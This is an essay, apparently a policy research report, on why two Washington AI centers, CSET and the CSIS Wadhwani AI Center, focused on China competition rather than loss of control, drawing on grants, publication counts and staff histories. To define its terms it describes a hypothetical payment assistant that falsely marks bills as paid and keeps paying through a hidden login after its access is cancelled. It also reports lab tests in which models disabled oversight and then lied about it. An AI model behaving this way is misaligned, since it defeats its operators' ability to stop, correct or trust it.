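# Why CSIS and CSET wrote about competition with China and little about loss of control of AI

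## The two centers and the explanations to be tested

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Wadhwani AI Center are research groups in Washington that advise the US government on artificial intelligence. CSET is part of Georgetown University. The Wadhwani AI Center is part of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit think tank that works mostly on defense and foreign policy. Both groups are known for their research on competition with China, including which countries can make advanced chips, where AI engineers train, and what the Chinese military buys. They wrote much less about the possibility of an AI system escaping the control of the people who run it.

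### CSET

Georgetown University opened CSET in its Walsh School of Foreign Service in January 2019, with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Georgetown described the new center as the largest in the United States on AI and policy. The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Helen Toner, who helped found the center, has led it since she succeeded Dewey Murdick in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

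CSET is large for a group with one subject. At its third anniversary, it reported 53 full-time staff, 165 reports and 357 translations of Russian and Chinese documents. Its staff has stayed at about fifty since. CSET's *Our Research* lists its main areas of inquiry as the foundations of AI ("talent, data and computational power") and the use of AI in national security, alongside policy tools and biotechnology.

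For a report published in September 2025, CSET researchers went through nearly 3,000 contract awards for AI-related defense work in China to see which companies were supplying the People's Liberation Army. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the findings as an exclusive, and the chairman of the House China committee spoke at a conference built around them. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) also described testimony to House and Senate committees, briefings for national security agencies, and free data tools such as a map of the chip supply chain. CSET writes for people who make decisions in government or brief those who do.

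### The CSIS program and its name

The CSIS program is younger and has changed its name. In April 2022 CSIS (2022) announced that Gregory Allen had joined to direct a new AI Governance Project. Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for getting the armed forces to adopt AI. The project was part of CSIS's existing Strategic Technologies Program.

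Six months later Allen wrote the paper that made the program famous, CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), about the export controls that the Biden administration had announced that October. The author note still lists him as director of the AI Governance Project. CSIS did not launch the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies until April 3, 2023. Allen was its founding director, and Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, gave $5 million (CSIS 2023). CSIS later shortened the name to the Wadhwani AI Center.

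The best-known report attributed to the Wadhwani Center came out about half a year before the center existed. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded the report, so anyone who wants to explain it by its funding has to look there.

According to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page, the staff advise officials of both parties through congressional testimony, private briefings and published reports. They also hold public events and release a podcast episode about every two weeks. Besides China, their work from 2025 and early 2026 covers other subjects, including Russian drones, Japan's approach to AI rules and the EU's AI Office. Aalok Mehta, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and Google, became director in November 2025 (CSIS, 2025).

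The two founding announcements differ on China. CSIS placed the United States and China "at the forefront" of a global contest for technological power. Georgetown's announcement of CSET did not mention China. Georgetown promised analysis of AI and national security, with ethics as a key focus, and Matheny spoke of "new risks" without naming any. The announcement therefore does not explain why CSET came to focus on China.

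### What kind of organization a think tank is

A policy think tank is somewhere between a university department and an advocacy group. In a department, professors choose questions that matter to their discipline, and other academics judge the answers. The work can succeed even if it takes six years and no official reads it. An advocacy group starts with a goal, such as a ban, a treaty or a budget line, and commissions research that helps achieve it. A think tank depends on being useful to people in office. A staffer preparing for a hearing, for example, may need twelve clear pages within days, from someone the other party won't dismiss.

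CSET is part of a university but works like a think tank. Its *Funding Policy* says that its agenda comes partly from questions policymakers send in and partly from gaps its staff notice. CSET also promises not to advocate or lobby. CSIS takes no positions as an institution and leaves opinions to its authors.

Those authors do express opinions. In his October 2022 paper, Allen called the new controls "astutely targeted" and urged the Commerce Department to put every Chinese designer of AI chips on its blacklist. Think tanks avoid campaigning more than they avoid making recommendations. Neutrality therefore left them free to advise the government on loss of control, so the fact that they wrote little about it needs explaining.

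### Loss of control, misalignment, misuse

People often run three different worries together. Suppose a small firm lets an AI assistant pay its suppliers.

Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm and the system does what they tell it. For example, a dishonest clerk might order the assistant to write fake invoices.

Now suppose the clerk is honest, but the firm scores the assistant on how few bills stay open, and the assistant starts marking unpaid bills as paid. This is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

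Finally, suppose the assistant starts paying sums above its limit. The owner cancels its access to the bank account, but the assistant keeps paying through a second login that the owner doesn't know about, and the money can't be recovered. This is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its authorized limits and its operators can no longer prevent or contain the result.

That last definition follows IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, another policy think tank. They think of loss of control as gradual. A model withholds information, then misleads people, and eventually acts against their wishes, while looking normal for most of that time. Their scale has five levels of severity, and the third and fourth differ in whether people can still reverse the damage.

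The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than thirty governments and international bodies helped to guide, uses a narrower definition. It limits the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, stories about an assistant that has a second login are at most an early sign. The choice of definition affects which of a think tank's papers count as being about loss of control. A paper on models that deceive their testers counts under the wide definition, but under the narrow one it is about a precursor. The wide definition is fairer to the two centers because it lets more of their work count as covering the subject.

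A misaligned system is more likely to get out of control, but misuse can also lead to loss of control, since Bengio and colleagues note that a person could instruct a system to undermine it. They name three conditions that would all have to hold: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do harm. The first two are mostly for laboratories to study. The third is an ordinary policy question about which systems a government allows to access a power grid or a payment network, and a think tank could have studied it in 2019 without running experiments.

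### The puzzle and five explanations

A funder alarmed about catastrophic AI risk paid to create CSET, and both CSET and the CSIS program had the attention of officials who could have acted on that risk. Yet both became known for their work on chips, talent and China, and wrote far less about loss of control.

Five explanations seem plausible. More than one can be true, and some reinforce others. For example, a center that hires from the Pentagon will hear what Pentagon officials want to know. It still matters which explanation accounts for most of the outcome, because each suggests a different remedy. Anyone who wanted the centers to write more about loss of control would have needed to start with Congress if officials never asked about it, or with the centers' hiring if the staff had the wrong training.

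**Government demand.** Maybe the two centers wrote little about loss of control because nobody in government asked about it. Government demand here means what officials and legislators request from think tanks through hearings, briefings, commissions and calls for comment. Demand was central to Matheny's pitch in 2019, when he told Georgetown University that demand on AI had "grown much faster than the supply" and that he wanted to keep pace with it.

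If demand from officials explains what the centers wrote, their papers should appear some months after hearings and laws and answer the questions officials raised there. One test is June 21, 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, launched his framework for AI legislation at CSIS. The event list on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page also includes a podcast episode from nine days earlier titled "AI Warnings Changed Everything". If the explanation is right, CSIS should have done more work on loss of control soon after Schumer's launch.

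Papers written before anyone asked for them count against this explanation, and CSET is proud of having written some. By CSET's account, its paper on why AI chips matter came out a year before chip shortages became front-page news. In the summer of 2025 it held a workshop on automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better ones, which CSET described as "largely absent from policy conversations". While he was director, Murdick told CSET that the center's funding left researchers free to pursue important topics without short-term deliverables. If CSET could write about chips before there was demand for it, it could presumably have done the same with loss of control.

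**Staff backgrounds.** People write about what they know. Toner says the founding plan was to build a team with data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise. Such a team would be more drawn to studying Chinese procurement data than how neural networks generalize. If this is right, the few papers on loss of control should come from the few authors with a technical or AI safety background, and the mix of subjects should shift when such people arrive or leave.

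Toner is an awkward case for the explanation based on staff backgrounds. According to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, she was an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI sector from Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, so at least one member of CSET's founding team knew both literatures. In addition, backgrounds explain the agenda only if the people came before it, since a center that has already settled on China will hire China specialists.

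**Standards of evidence.** CSET's staff like to study things they can count, such as contracts, patents and chip shipments. Toner has called the data team the core of an "evidence-driven, data-driven model". In 2019, no AI system was capable enough for anyone to measure how it might escape human control. That has changed. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

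If evidence standards held the centers back, they should publish little on loss of control until such tests exist, then publish more, and the new papers should rely on the tests. Capable chatbots and concern in the Senate appeared within months of each other, so separating evidence from demand requires looking at what the papers discuss. A paper prompted by Congress will discuss a bill or a hearing, while one made possible by an experiment will discuss the experiment.

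If thin data ruled out writing about loss of control, it should also have ruled out guesswork about China. In his paper, Allen inferred the administration's beliefs and aims from rules published that same month, and forecast serious damage to Chinese chipmakers. He may have judged well, but he was relying on judgment rather than a dataset. CSIS never promoted itself as data-driven the way CSET did, so from the start, lack of evidence looks more promising as an explanation for CSET than for CSIS.

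**The funder's own strategy.** Open Philanthropy may have intended CSET to do the kind of work it did. A funder worried about catastrophic risk could sensibly decide that Washington first needed a center officials trusted, and that useful work on subjects officials already cared about would earn that trust. It could also have left the risk research to its other grantees. In either case, the grant documents should mention expertise, credibility or influence more than particular risks, and CSET's agenda should change when the funder's thinking changes. CSET's promise of independence from its funders doesn't rule out this explanation, because a funder can leave a center alone as a deliberate strategy.

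The CSIS program offers a partial check on whether Open Philanthropy's strategy explains CSET's choice of subjects. The funders CSIS named in 2022 and 2023 were Schmidt Futures and Wadhwani. If CSIS chose much the same subjects with different funders, Open Philanthropy's strategy can't be the full explanation, and may explain only why it was satisfied with CSET's work.

People at the centers may have considered loss of control and **judged it too remote** to deserve their time. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite discount the risk because they think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first.

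People who considered the risk and set it aside would usually have left some record of that judgment, such as a paper that weighs the risk, a strategy document or an interview. If they reached it honestly, they should also have revised it as AI systems improved. A lack of papers on loss of control doesn't support this explanation over the other four, because it fits them all equally well. Finding no written record of the judgment would be only weak evidence against this explanation, since such judgments often stay private. It would be much stronger evidence against it if a senior researcher wrote before 2023 that the risk was serious and their center still published little about it.

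## What the centers published from 2019 to 2022

It makes sense to check that the two centers wrote little about loss of control before explaining why. The best years to check are 2019 to 2022, because they came before Schumer launched his framework at CSIS in June 2023. A center that wrote about loss of control in those years did so without that push from the Senate.

### Counting the papers

Nobody seems to have published a count that compares how much US think tanks wrote about competition with China and about loss of control of AI. Zhang, Han and Liu (2024), in *Research on the Cognitive Characteristics of U.S. Think Tanks*, came closest. They ran topic models, which group texts by the words they share, on 78 reports from nine US think tanks. But they chose only reports about China's AI, because they wanted to help China plan a response. A sample chosen that way makes every think tank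 look preoccupied with China, even one that wrote mostly about other subjects.

CSET's own totals don't help much either, because CSET doesn't break them down by subject. It claimed more than 120 reports in August 2021 and had reached 165 by its third anniversary. *Must Read Research*, CSET's December 2023 guide for new readers, gives a total of more than 200.

A rough count is still possible because CSET lists its publications by date, with a short abstract for most of them. Its lists for parts of September and October 2020, May and June 2021, December 2021, and January and February 2022 contain 30 items other than translations. The table below counts each item once, under the main subject of its title and abstract. "AI safety" means work on AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended.

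| Main subject | Items |
|---|---|
| US research policy and the mapping of science | 7 |
| China's technology, universities and research | 6 |
| Talent, immigration and chips | 5 |
| AI companies and investment | 4 |
| Cybersecurity and disinformation | 3 |
| AI safety | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Going by their abstracts, neither of the two safety items is about loss of control.

The thirty items are a small, non-random sample of CSET's output. Some could go in a different row. For example, testimony about Chinese universities that train hackers for the state is listed under China, but it could just as well go under cybersecurity. The sample also leaves out March and July 2021, when CSET published two of its main safety papers, so it may understate the share of safety work.

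Six of the 30 are about China, fewer than CSET's reputation would suggest. But the same lists also contain translations of twelve documents, eleven of them Chinese.

A second estimate comes from CSET's own subject labels. CSET labels six of its papers from before 2023 "AI safety", but not a 2021 paper on AI accidents that plainly belongs there, so the number is at least seven. Seven is about 4 percent of the 165 reports from the first three years. The true share could be higher if other papers also lack the label, or lower because CSET kept publishing through 2022. By either method, the share on safety appears to be well under a tenth.

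CSET's staff seem to have seen their output in much the same way. In *Must Read Research*, they warned new readers that "you could spend days just reading reports on semiconductors, China, or technical talent". CSET's three-year report has highlighted sections on immigration, the AI workforce, chips, cybersecurity, China and the center's map of scientific research, but none on safety.

### Talent, money and the Chinese military

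CSET argued for making it easier for foreign students in American laboratories to stay in the United States, even though some of them could take what they learn home.

The argument starts from the idea that AI depends on a limited supply of very skilled people. China has graduated more PhDs in science and engineering than the United States since the mid-2000s, and CSET projected that the gap would grow. The United States can make up some of the difference with people from abroad, but only if they stay after their studies. CSET found that more than 90 percent of international students who finished AI-related PhDs in the United States were still in the country the following year, and more than 80 percent were there after five years. In a CSET brief cited by the *New York Times*, Remco Zwetsloot, Jacob Feldgoise and James Dunham found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed doctorates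 stayed for at least five years.

CSET applied the same reasoning to chips. In *The Chipmakers*, published in September 2020, Will Hunt and Zwetsloot studied the US semiconductor workforce and concluded that limits on immigration were directly at odds with the government's efforts to secure its supply chains.

Even when stay rates are high, a few people who leave with sensitive knowledge could do a lot of damage. To address this risk, CSET proposed a new institution to protect American research and kept a public tracker of the Chinese programs that recruit scientists abroad. But its main advice was to make it easier for foreign talent to come and stay. CSET reported that in January 2022 the Biden administration made more foreign graduates eligible to work after their degrees and expanded the criteria for a visa for people of extraordinary ability. CSET had recommended both changes in 2019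 and 2020. The administration may not have been following CSET's advice, but the timing shows that the talent research dealt with decisions officials were about to make.

CSET presented this work as part of a contest between countries. When Diana Gehlhaus set out the next phase of the workforce research in November 2021, CSET said the goal was to help the United States keep its competitive advantage in AI talent.

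CSET also studied spending on AI. Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang tracked investment in privately held AI companies from 2015 to 2019. They found nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment in 2019, and CSET reported that US companies received 64 percent of it. People in Washington had been repeating an estimate that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research and development. CSET's researchers concluded in 2019 that this was probably about ten times too high.

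CSET published *Messier than Oil*, a brief by Husanjot Chahal about which military had the advantage in data. Other researchers compared the scientific output of China and the United States, and CSET reported that the result depends on how finely science is divided. Only those two countries ever come first in broad fields, but others lead in narrow fields that together account for more than a third of the world's research papers.

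CSET's best-known work on the Chinese military in this period was *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy. Fedasiuk told the *Washington Post* that large gaps in US export controls let the Chinese military get American equipment, information and capital. Pentagon officials also used CSET's research to calm fears about China. Mark Lewis, a former senior research official there, recalled colleagues saying that "according to CSET China is not 10 feet tall".

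Some of the work on cybersecurity dealt more directly with how AI models behave. In May 2021 CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of misuse in which Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova tested whether GPT-3, then a leading language model from OpenAI, could write disinformation. They found that it could produce effective text for a range of disinformation tasks, especially when a person worked with it.

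The experiment shows that some of CSET's staff could run tests on a frontier AI model in 2021, so a total lack of technical skill can't be why CSET wrote little about loss of control. But GPT-3 only produced text and couldn't act by itself, so no one could have used it to test much about AI escaping human control. The experiment therefore fits the explanation based on standards of evidence better than the one based on staff backgrounds.

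### The papers on AI safety

CSET's most systematic work on safety was a series of short papers, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, which began in March 2021 and had four installments by December. CSET used "AI safety" to mean machine learning research on the causes of unintended behavior and on tools to make systems work safely and reliably. The introductory paper sorted safety problems into robustness, assurance and specification.

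A robust system keeps working when conditions change or when someone tampers with its input. CSET devoted a paper to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model get them wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice, such as a few shifted pixels in a photograph. Assurance means being able to tell whether a system is working as it should. Here CSET concentrated on interpretability, meaning methods for finding out how a model arrives at its output.

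An AI system has a specification problem when the goal its designers wrote down differs from the goal they had in mind, as with the assistant that marked unpaid bills as paid. Tim Rudner and Helen Toner's paper on specification, which CSET published in December 2021, was therefore about a main cause of misalignment.

In its summaries of the four papers, CSET describes modern machine learning systems that fail to work as intended. That is much closer to loss of control than anything in the talent or investment research, but a firm can have a misaligned assistant and still switch it off. The summaries don't mention systems that keep running after their operators have tried to stop them.

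*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) described for policymakers the harm that machine learning failures could cause. It started from the premise that machine learning is powerful but fragile. A model can fail without warning and take down the system around it, and this becomes more serious as people put models into cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons. The paper presented a range of hypothetical scenarios based on trends that were already visible, and it urged the government to invest more in safety research.

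In one scenario, a missile defense system's software mistakes glare for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

In this scenario an AI system sets off a catastrophe, but it is less clear whether this is loss of control. By definition, loss of control requires that a system act outside its authorized limits and that its operators be unable to contain the result. The operators can't contain the result here, but the system arguably stayed within its limits, because its job was to shoot at incoming missiles and it shot at what it mistook for missiles. The disaster could happen without the system having a goal of its own or resisting anyone. Better image recognition would prevent it, as would requiring an officer to confirm every launch, but neither would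 be enough against a system that was working around its operators.

CSET was willing to publish hypothetical scenarios, which also weakens the idea that it avoided loss of control because it lacked data. Nobody had data on a war that started with a misread reflection, but CSET published that scenario because its authors could connect it to failures that people had already seen. By that standard, a paper on loss of control would have been harder to write in 2021, since there were fewer failures to connect it to.

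*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, February 2022) instead measured the research field, looking for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out what people want from their behavior or feedback, so nobody has to write the goal down in full. Toner and Acharya used CSET's Map of Science, a database that groups scientific papers into clusters by which ones cite each other.

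Toner and Acharya found eight clusters that contained a significant amount of such research, and described the trends and key papers in each. The whole map had around 126,000 active clusters, according to Dewey Murdick, CSET's director at the time. CSET was good at this kind of study, and reward learning bears directly on misalignment. But an official can't use a map of who is researching a problem to judge how likely the problem is or what to do about it.

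A few other publications touched on the subject through international relations. CSET published a policy brief on how the great powers could pursue AI safety and security while competing with each other. Another CSET brief covered how countries could verify that others were keeping to limits on military AI. Both could be useful if governments ever agreed to restrict dangerous systems. CSET also commented on a draft framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It helped the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, design a way to classify AI systems that would show which ones carry more risk.

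Toner co-wrote the paper on specification, the study of research clusters and *AI Accidents*. That fits the explanation based on staff backgrounds but also complicates it, because as a former Open Philanthropy analyst she very probably knew the arguments about more advanced systems. As CSET's director of strategy, she was also in a good position to write about them. She wrote for policymakers about fragile present-day systems instead, which looks more like a choice than a gap in anyone's knowledge.

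### Paying others to study advanced systems

CSET came closest to addressing loss of control of AI through its Foundational Research Grants, a program it launched in 2022 to fund outside technical teams. Its own fellows and analysts did most of its other research. *Foundational Research Grants* states that the program's purpose is to explore technical topics that could matter for national security "over the long term".

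One of the topics was assurance for general-purpose AI. A hospital can test a system that only reads X-rays on thousands of images before relying on it. But a general-purpose model might both write code and book flights, so nobody can list in advance all the situations to test. CSET noted that models were quickly becoming larger, more capable and more general, and doubted that existing methods of checking autonomous systems would work for them. In a later call for research ideas, it asked whether established approaches to safety engineering could deal with the concerns about large deep learning models.

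People can't rule out losing control of a system unless they can be confident that it will stay within its limits in situations they haven't tested. The grants were therefore about advanced systems in a way that *AI Accidents* wasn't. But they were still about testing, and CSET didn't mention escape or deception when it described the program. The grants also started too late to produce much research by the end of 2022.

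CSET may have paid outsiders because its own staff couldn't do the work, which would support the explanation based on staff backgrounds. Or it may have wanted evidence to exist before its analysts wrote about the subject, which would support the explanation based on standards of evidence. Either way, CSET's leaders knew by 2022 that there was a gap in knowledge about advanced systems, and they thought filling it was worth paying for. The subject wasn't yet central to how they presented the center. In his letter on 2022, Murdick included visas, the CHIPS Act, export controls and disinformation among the highlights, and mentioned the grants only when he described how CSET had reorganized.

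Murdick had also spoken publicly about the larger risk. In *CSET*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Schneider asked him how Open Philanthropy's fears about AI affected the center. Murdick replied that if people "screw up AI", there are "existential risks to humanity in the long term". He added that people could also get it wrong right now, and that CSET's short-term advice to busy policymakers would help avoid the long-term risks. The interview probably took place around early 2022, since Schneider credited CSET with over 100 translations and the center had 118 online by then.

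Murdick didn't dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation that the centers judged it too remote. But he did consider it a long-term risk, and he thought near-term work was the way to deal with it. An analyst who agreed could spend a whole career on visas and chips and believe the work was helping with existential risk. Murdick gave no example, however, of how a paper on visas would make an advanced system easier to control.

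### What CSIS wrote

There is much less to examine at CSIS, and no comparable count exists. Its AI Governance Project started in April 2022, so CSIS had no such program for most of the four years. The project's most influential publication by far in the remaining nine months or so was Gregory Allen's paper on the October export controls, which belongs with China-competition research under any sorting rule.

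Allen had that interest before he joined CSIS. In 2019, before he joined the Pentagon's AI office, he published *Understanding China's AI Strategy* with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. His earlier work suggests that hiring partly explains CSIS's direction.

CSIS is not known to have produced an equivalent of the *Key Concepts* papers or the research grants in these years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because CSIS is large and its other programs could have published on AI risk without anyone connecting that work to Allen's project.

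### How little is "little"?

CSET wrote little about loss of control from 2019 to 2022, but it did not ignore AI safety. At least seven of its papers dealt with safety in some form, mostly covering failures of existing systems, research trends or relations between governments, and it was explaining specification problems to policymakers as early as 2021. The grants went further than the papers, but they came at the very end of the period.

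The description fits CSIS's best-known work, but that doesn't mean much for a project less than a year old. CSIS's choices only become informative from 2023 on, when it had a dedicated center and Congress was talking about its subject. Before then, almost all the choices that need explaining are CSET's.

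## What the founding grant and the donors asked for

CSET made those choices with money that came mostly from one donor, Open Philanthropy, which published its reasons for giving in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a summary of the January 2019 grant. CSET's staff reviewed the summary before it went online, and both sides knew that officials might read it. So the summary is better evidence of the aims Open Philanthropy was comfortable making public than of all its aims.

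### The case for $55 million

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI kept improving quickly, governments would face more and more calls to act. They might respond with regulation or large amounts of funding, and the details, which were hard to foresee in 2019, could greatly affect how much good or harm AI did. Open Philanthropy therefore saw value in having good advisers in Washington before those decisions came up.

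The funder thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and "emergent effects", which come from the way the parts of a system interact. Its examples were arms races and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. It also thought that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make these risks much worse.

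Open Philanthropy then listed three goals, which it said CSET had chosen:

- assess technology around the world, especially in countries of interest to US policy communities;
- write reports and give briefings that offer policymakers practical options;
- prepare staff, students and others for key policy jobs.

None of the three goals covers accidents, emergent effects or control. Under the first goal, officials' interests also determine which countries CSET studies, and in early 2019 officials in Washington were surely more interested in China than in any other country. In that sense, government demand was part of the plan from the start, and a center that just pursued these goals would have written a lot about China.

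The three goals would address the fears only if the staff connected the two. Open Philanthropy described Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, as unusually attentive to risks from new technology, and it expected his team to give "safety-conscious" advice. It seems to have hoped that officials would come to trust the team and share its concern about accidents. This could work, but only if the advisers raised the subject when it mattered, and the three goals included no way to check whether they had.

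### The fear of regulating too early

Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could fail. Advanced AI might be too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice about it yet. CSET might also do harm just by drawing attention to AI as a security issue, which could lead to heavy government involvement, especially regulation. Open Philanthropy worried that such involvement would be premature in 2019, but it trusted CSET to "communicate carefully".

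Few things would have been more likely to attract the kind of attention the funder was worried about than a stark paper on AI escaping human control. Anyone at CSET thinking about such a paper therefore had a reason to hold back. Nothing else in the summary comes as close to explaining why CSET wrote so little on the subject.

But this was a worry, not an instruction. It also applied to any research that might make officials want to intervene, including the chip research, which CSET published freely. So the worry may explain the calm tone of CSET's safety papers, but it can't by itself explain why there were so few.

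### Danzig's argument

Open Philanthropy supported its point about superiority by citing a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report's subtitle begins "Managing Loss of Control".

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig accepted that the US military had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but denied that having it would make the country safe. People usually defend superiority as a way to deter attacks. Deterrence only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent accidents. An enemy general may hold back because American drones are better than his, but that doesn't fix a fault in the drones' software.

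Superiority can even add to the danger. Other countries soon copy a new technology, and many of them will probably spend less on safety than the United States does. Each copy is another complex system that can fail or interact with the others in unplanned ways. Danzig concluded that the American security establishment would lose control of its creations on a number of occasions. He thought that nobody could reliably estimate the risk, and that keeping "humans in the loop", a common proposal for managing it, did little good and would do less over time.

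Danzig recommended planning for accidents with some of the energy the military puts into planning for attacks. He wanted engineers to design systems that limit the damage when they fail, because adding control once everyone depends on a technology is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own systems, through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that one country releases by accident can hurt all the others.

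Danzig used "loss of control" more broadly than people who work on AI safety usually do. His examples include radiation leaks, and the technology doesn't have to be evading human control. The missile defense scenario in CSET's *AI Accidents* fits his argument well because it starts with a malfunction, not an attack. Anyone who had read the grant summary would have expected CSET to publish papers like that one, so it is surprising that it published so few.

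Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the report it cited. In 2017, it gave CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could finish his manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Helen Toner, who later helped found CSET, handled the grant. Open Philanthropy made a second grant of $400,352 to spread the same ideas among US officials and security leaders abroad.

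The funder said it backed Danzig because it already broadly agreed with him and because his experience made him a good person to bring the message to the security community. Citing his report therefore adds no independent support for the funder's view. But the funder had paid about $660,000 to warn security officials directly about losing control of technology, which suggests that its view was sincere. That sum is a little over 1 percent of what it then gave CSET.

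### Advisers or alignment researchers?

The founding grant paid for advisers. Open Philanthropy separately funded alignment research, which is technical work on getting AI systems to reliably do what their designers want.

Luke Muehlhauser investigated the AI grants to CSET for the funder. In a 2020 blog post, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he sorted the funder's AI grants, apart from technical alignment work, into four kinds. He gave CSET as an example of training and advice for governments and companies, especially on issues "such as great power technology competition". He put work on how to gain high confidence in advanced AI systems, which is much closer to loss of control, under another heading with other examples.

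He wrote this almost two years after the founding grant, so he may have been describing what CSET had become rather than what he had asked for. But the funder knew by then that CSET was working on great-power competition, considered that work useful, and later gave CSET tens of millions more.

The funder paid for this even though it was worried about catastrophe. Muehlhauser explained that it often couldn't tell whether a policy would make things better or worse. Tighter AI rules in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe or push AI development into countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative.

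Uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm makes it much less attractive. Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing roughly nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If half of that 60 percent is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000.

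A grant to campaign for a particular AI safety law would have required the funder to pick the law in 2019. Funding a center of trusted advisers was one way to avoid this, because its staff could wait to see which policies looked good and then support those.

Muehlhauser also said the funder would pay for work on immediate problems if it had a decent chance of improving how "transformative AI" turned out, by which he meant AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The grantee didn't need to be interested in transformative AI. The work he suspected had helped included data-driven studies of chip supply chains and the AI workforce, though he presumed each had helped only a very small amount.

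Two of the funder's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, gave much the same account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* in 2025. They wrote that in the early years the funder had set up institutions, trained people and given grantees a lot of freedom. Many of those grantees disagreed with one another about what the risks were, and the funder was happy with that. By 2025, the dangers that particularly concerned Berger and Oehlsen included humanity losing control of advanced AI agents. They also wrote that it was very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries.

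The 2019 summary warns about pursuing superiority single-mindedly but has no such endorsement of competition. The two statements are compatible, and Danzig accepted the case for superiority, but the emphasis had changed. CSET's staff had little reason to think their main funder disliked research on competition.

This evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's own strategy explains why it was satisfied with a center that wrote little about loss of control. The strategy doesn't explain why CSET chose the subjects it did, because Open Philanthropy left that choice to CSET.

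### Adding up the grants

Reports of how much Open Philanthropy gave CSET differ by several million dollars. Its own grant summaries give these amounts:

| Grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launching CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| Follow-up to August 2021 | $3.33 million over three years | A study of risky research in biology |

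These grants add up to $105.25 million. The $42 million increase that CSET announced in 2021 was very probably the last two grants together, which come to $42.25 million. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a lower figure of $97 million. That is the sum of $55 million and $42 million, so the newspaper seems to have missed the $8 million grant from January 2021.

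Open Philanthropy gave CSET the smallest grant, $3.33 million, to find out how much biology research is "dual-use", meaning that it could help people make weapons as well as medicines, and how dangerous that research is. This grant may be the most informative, because it shows that the funder could write a grant for a particular risk when it wanted CSET to study one. The three much larger grants were for AI, and none included a request to study loss of control.

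### After Matheny left

In 2019, Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's leadership was a substantial part of the case for the grant, and that it would "need to reconsider" its support if he left. His departure tested what the funder cared about. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021, according to the Washington Examiner.

Five months later, Open Philanthropy made the $38.92 million grant. It provided about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the founding grant, and was in addition to the earlier funding. Open Philanthropy's very short summary of the new grant doesn't name a director or mention any reconsideration. In January, Open Philanthropy had still named Matheny as CSET's leader.

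The funder may well have reconsidered in private and decided CSET was fine without him. Dewey Murdick, his successor, certainly thought CSET had earned the money. He told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one validated the center's effect on policy. In the same article, Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, said the funder could trust CSET to pursue the mission in the grant agreement.

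The third goal on the founding list was to prepare people for key policy jobs, and Matheny had left for one of the most important in his field. A funder that wanted well-placed advisers could easily have seen his departure as a success.

After Matheny left, the funder gave CSET general support. If it had been relying on him personally to keep CSET focused on accidents and emergent effects, it would have made sense to attach conditions. So by 2021 the funder was probably content with CSET's choice of subjects, including the small share of work on safety.

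### The other donors

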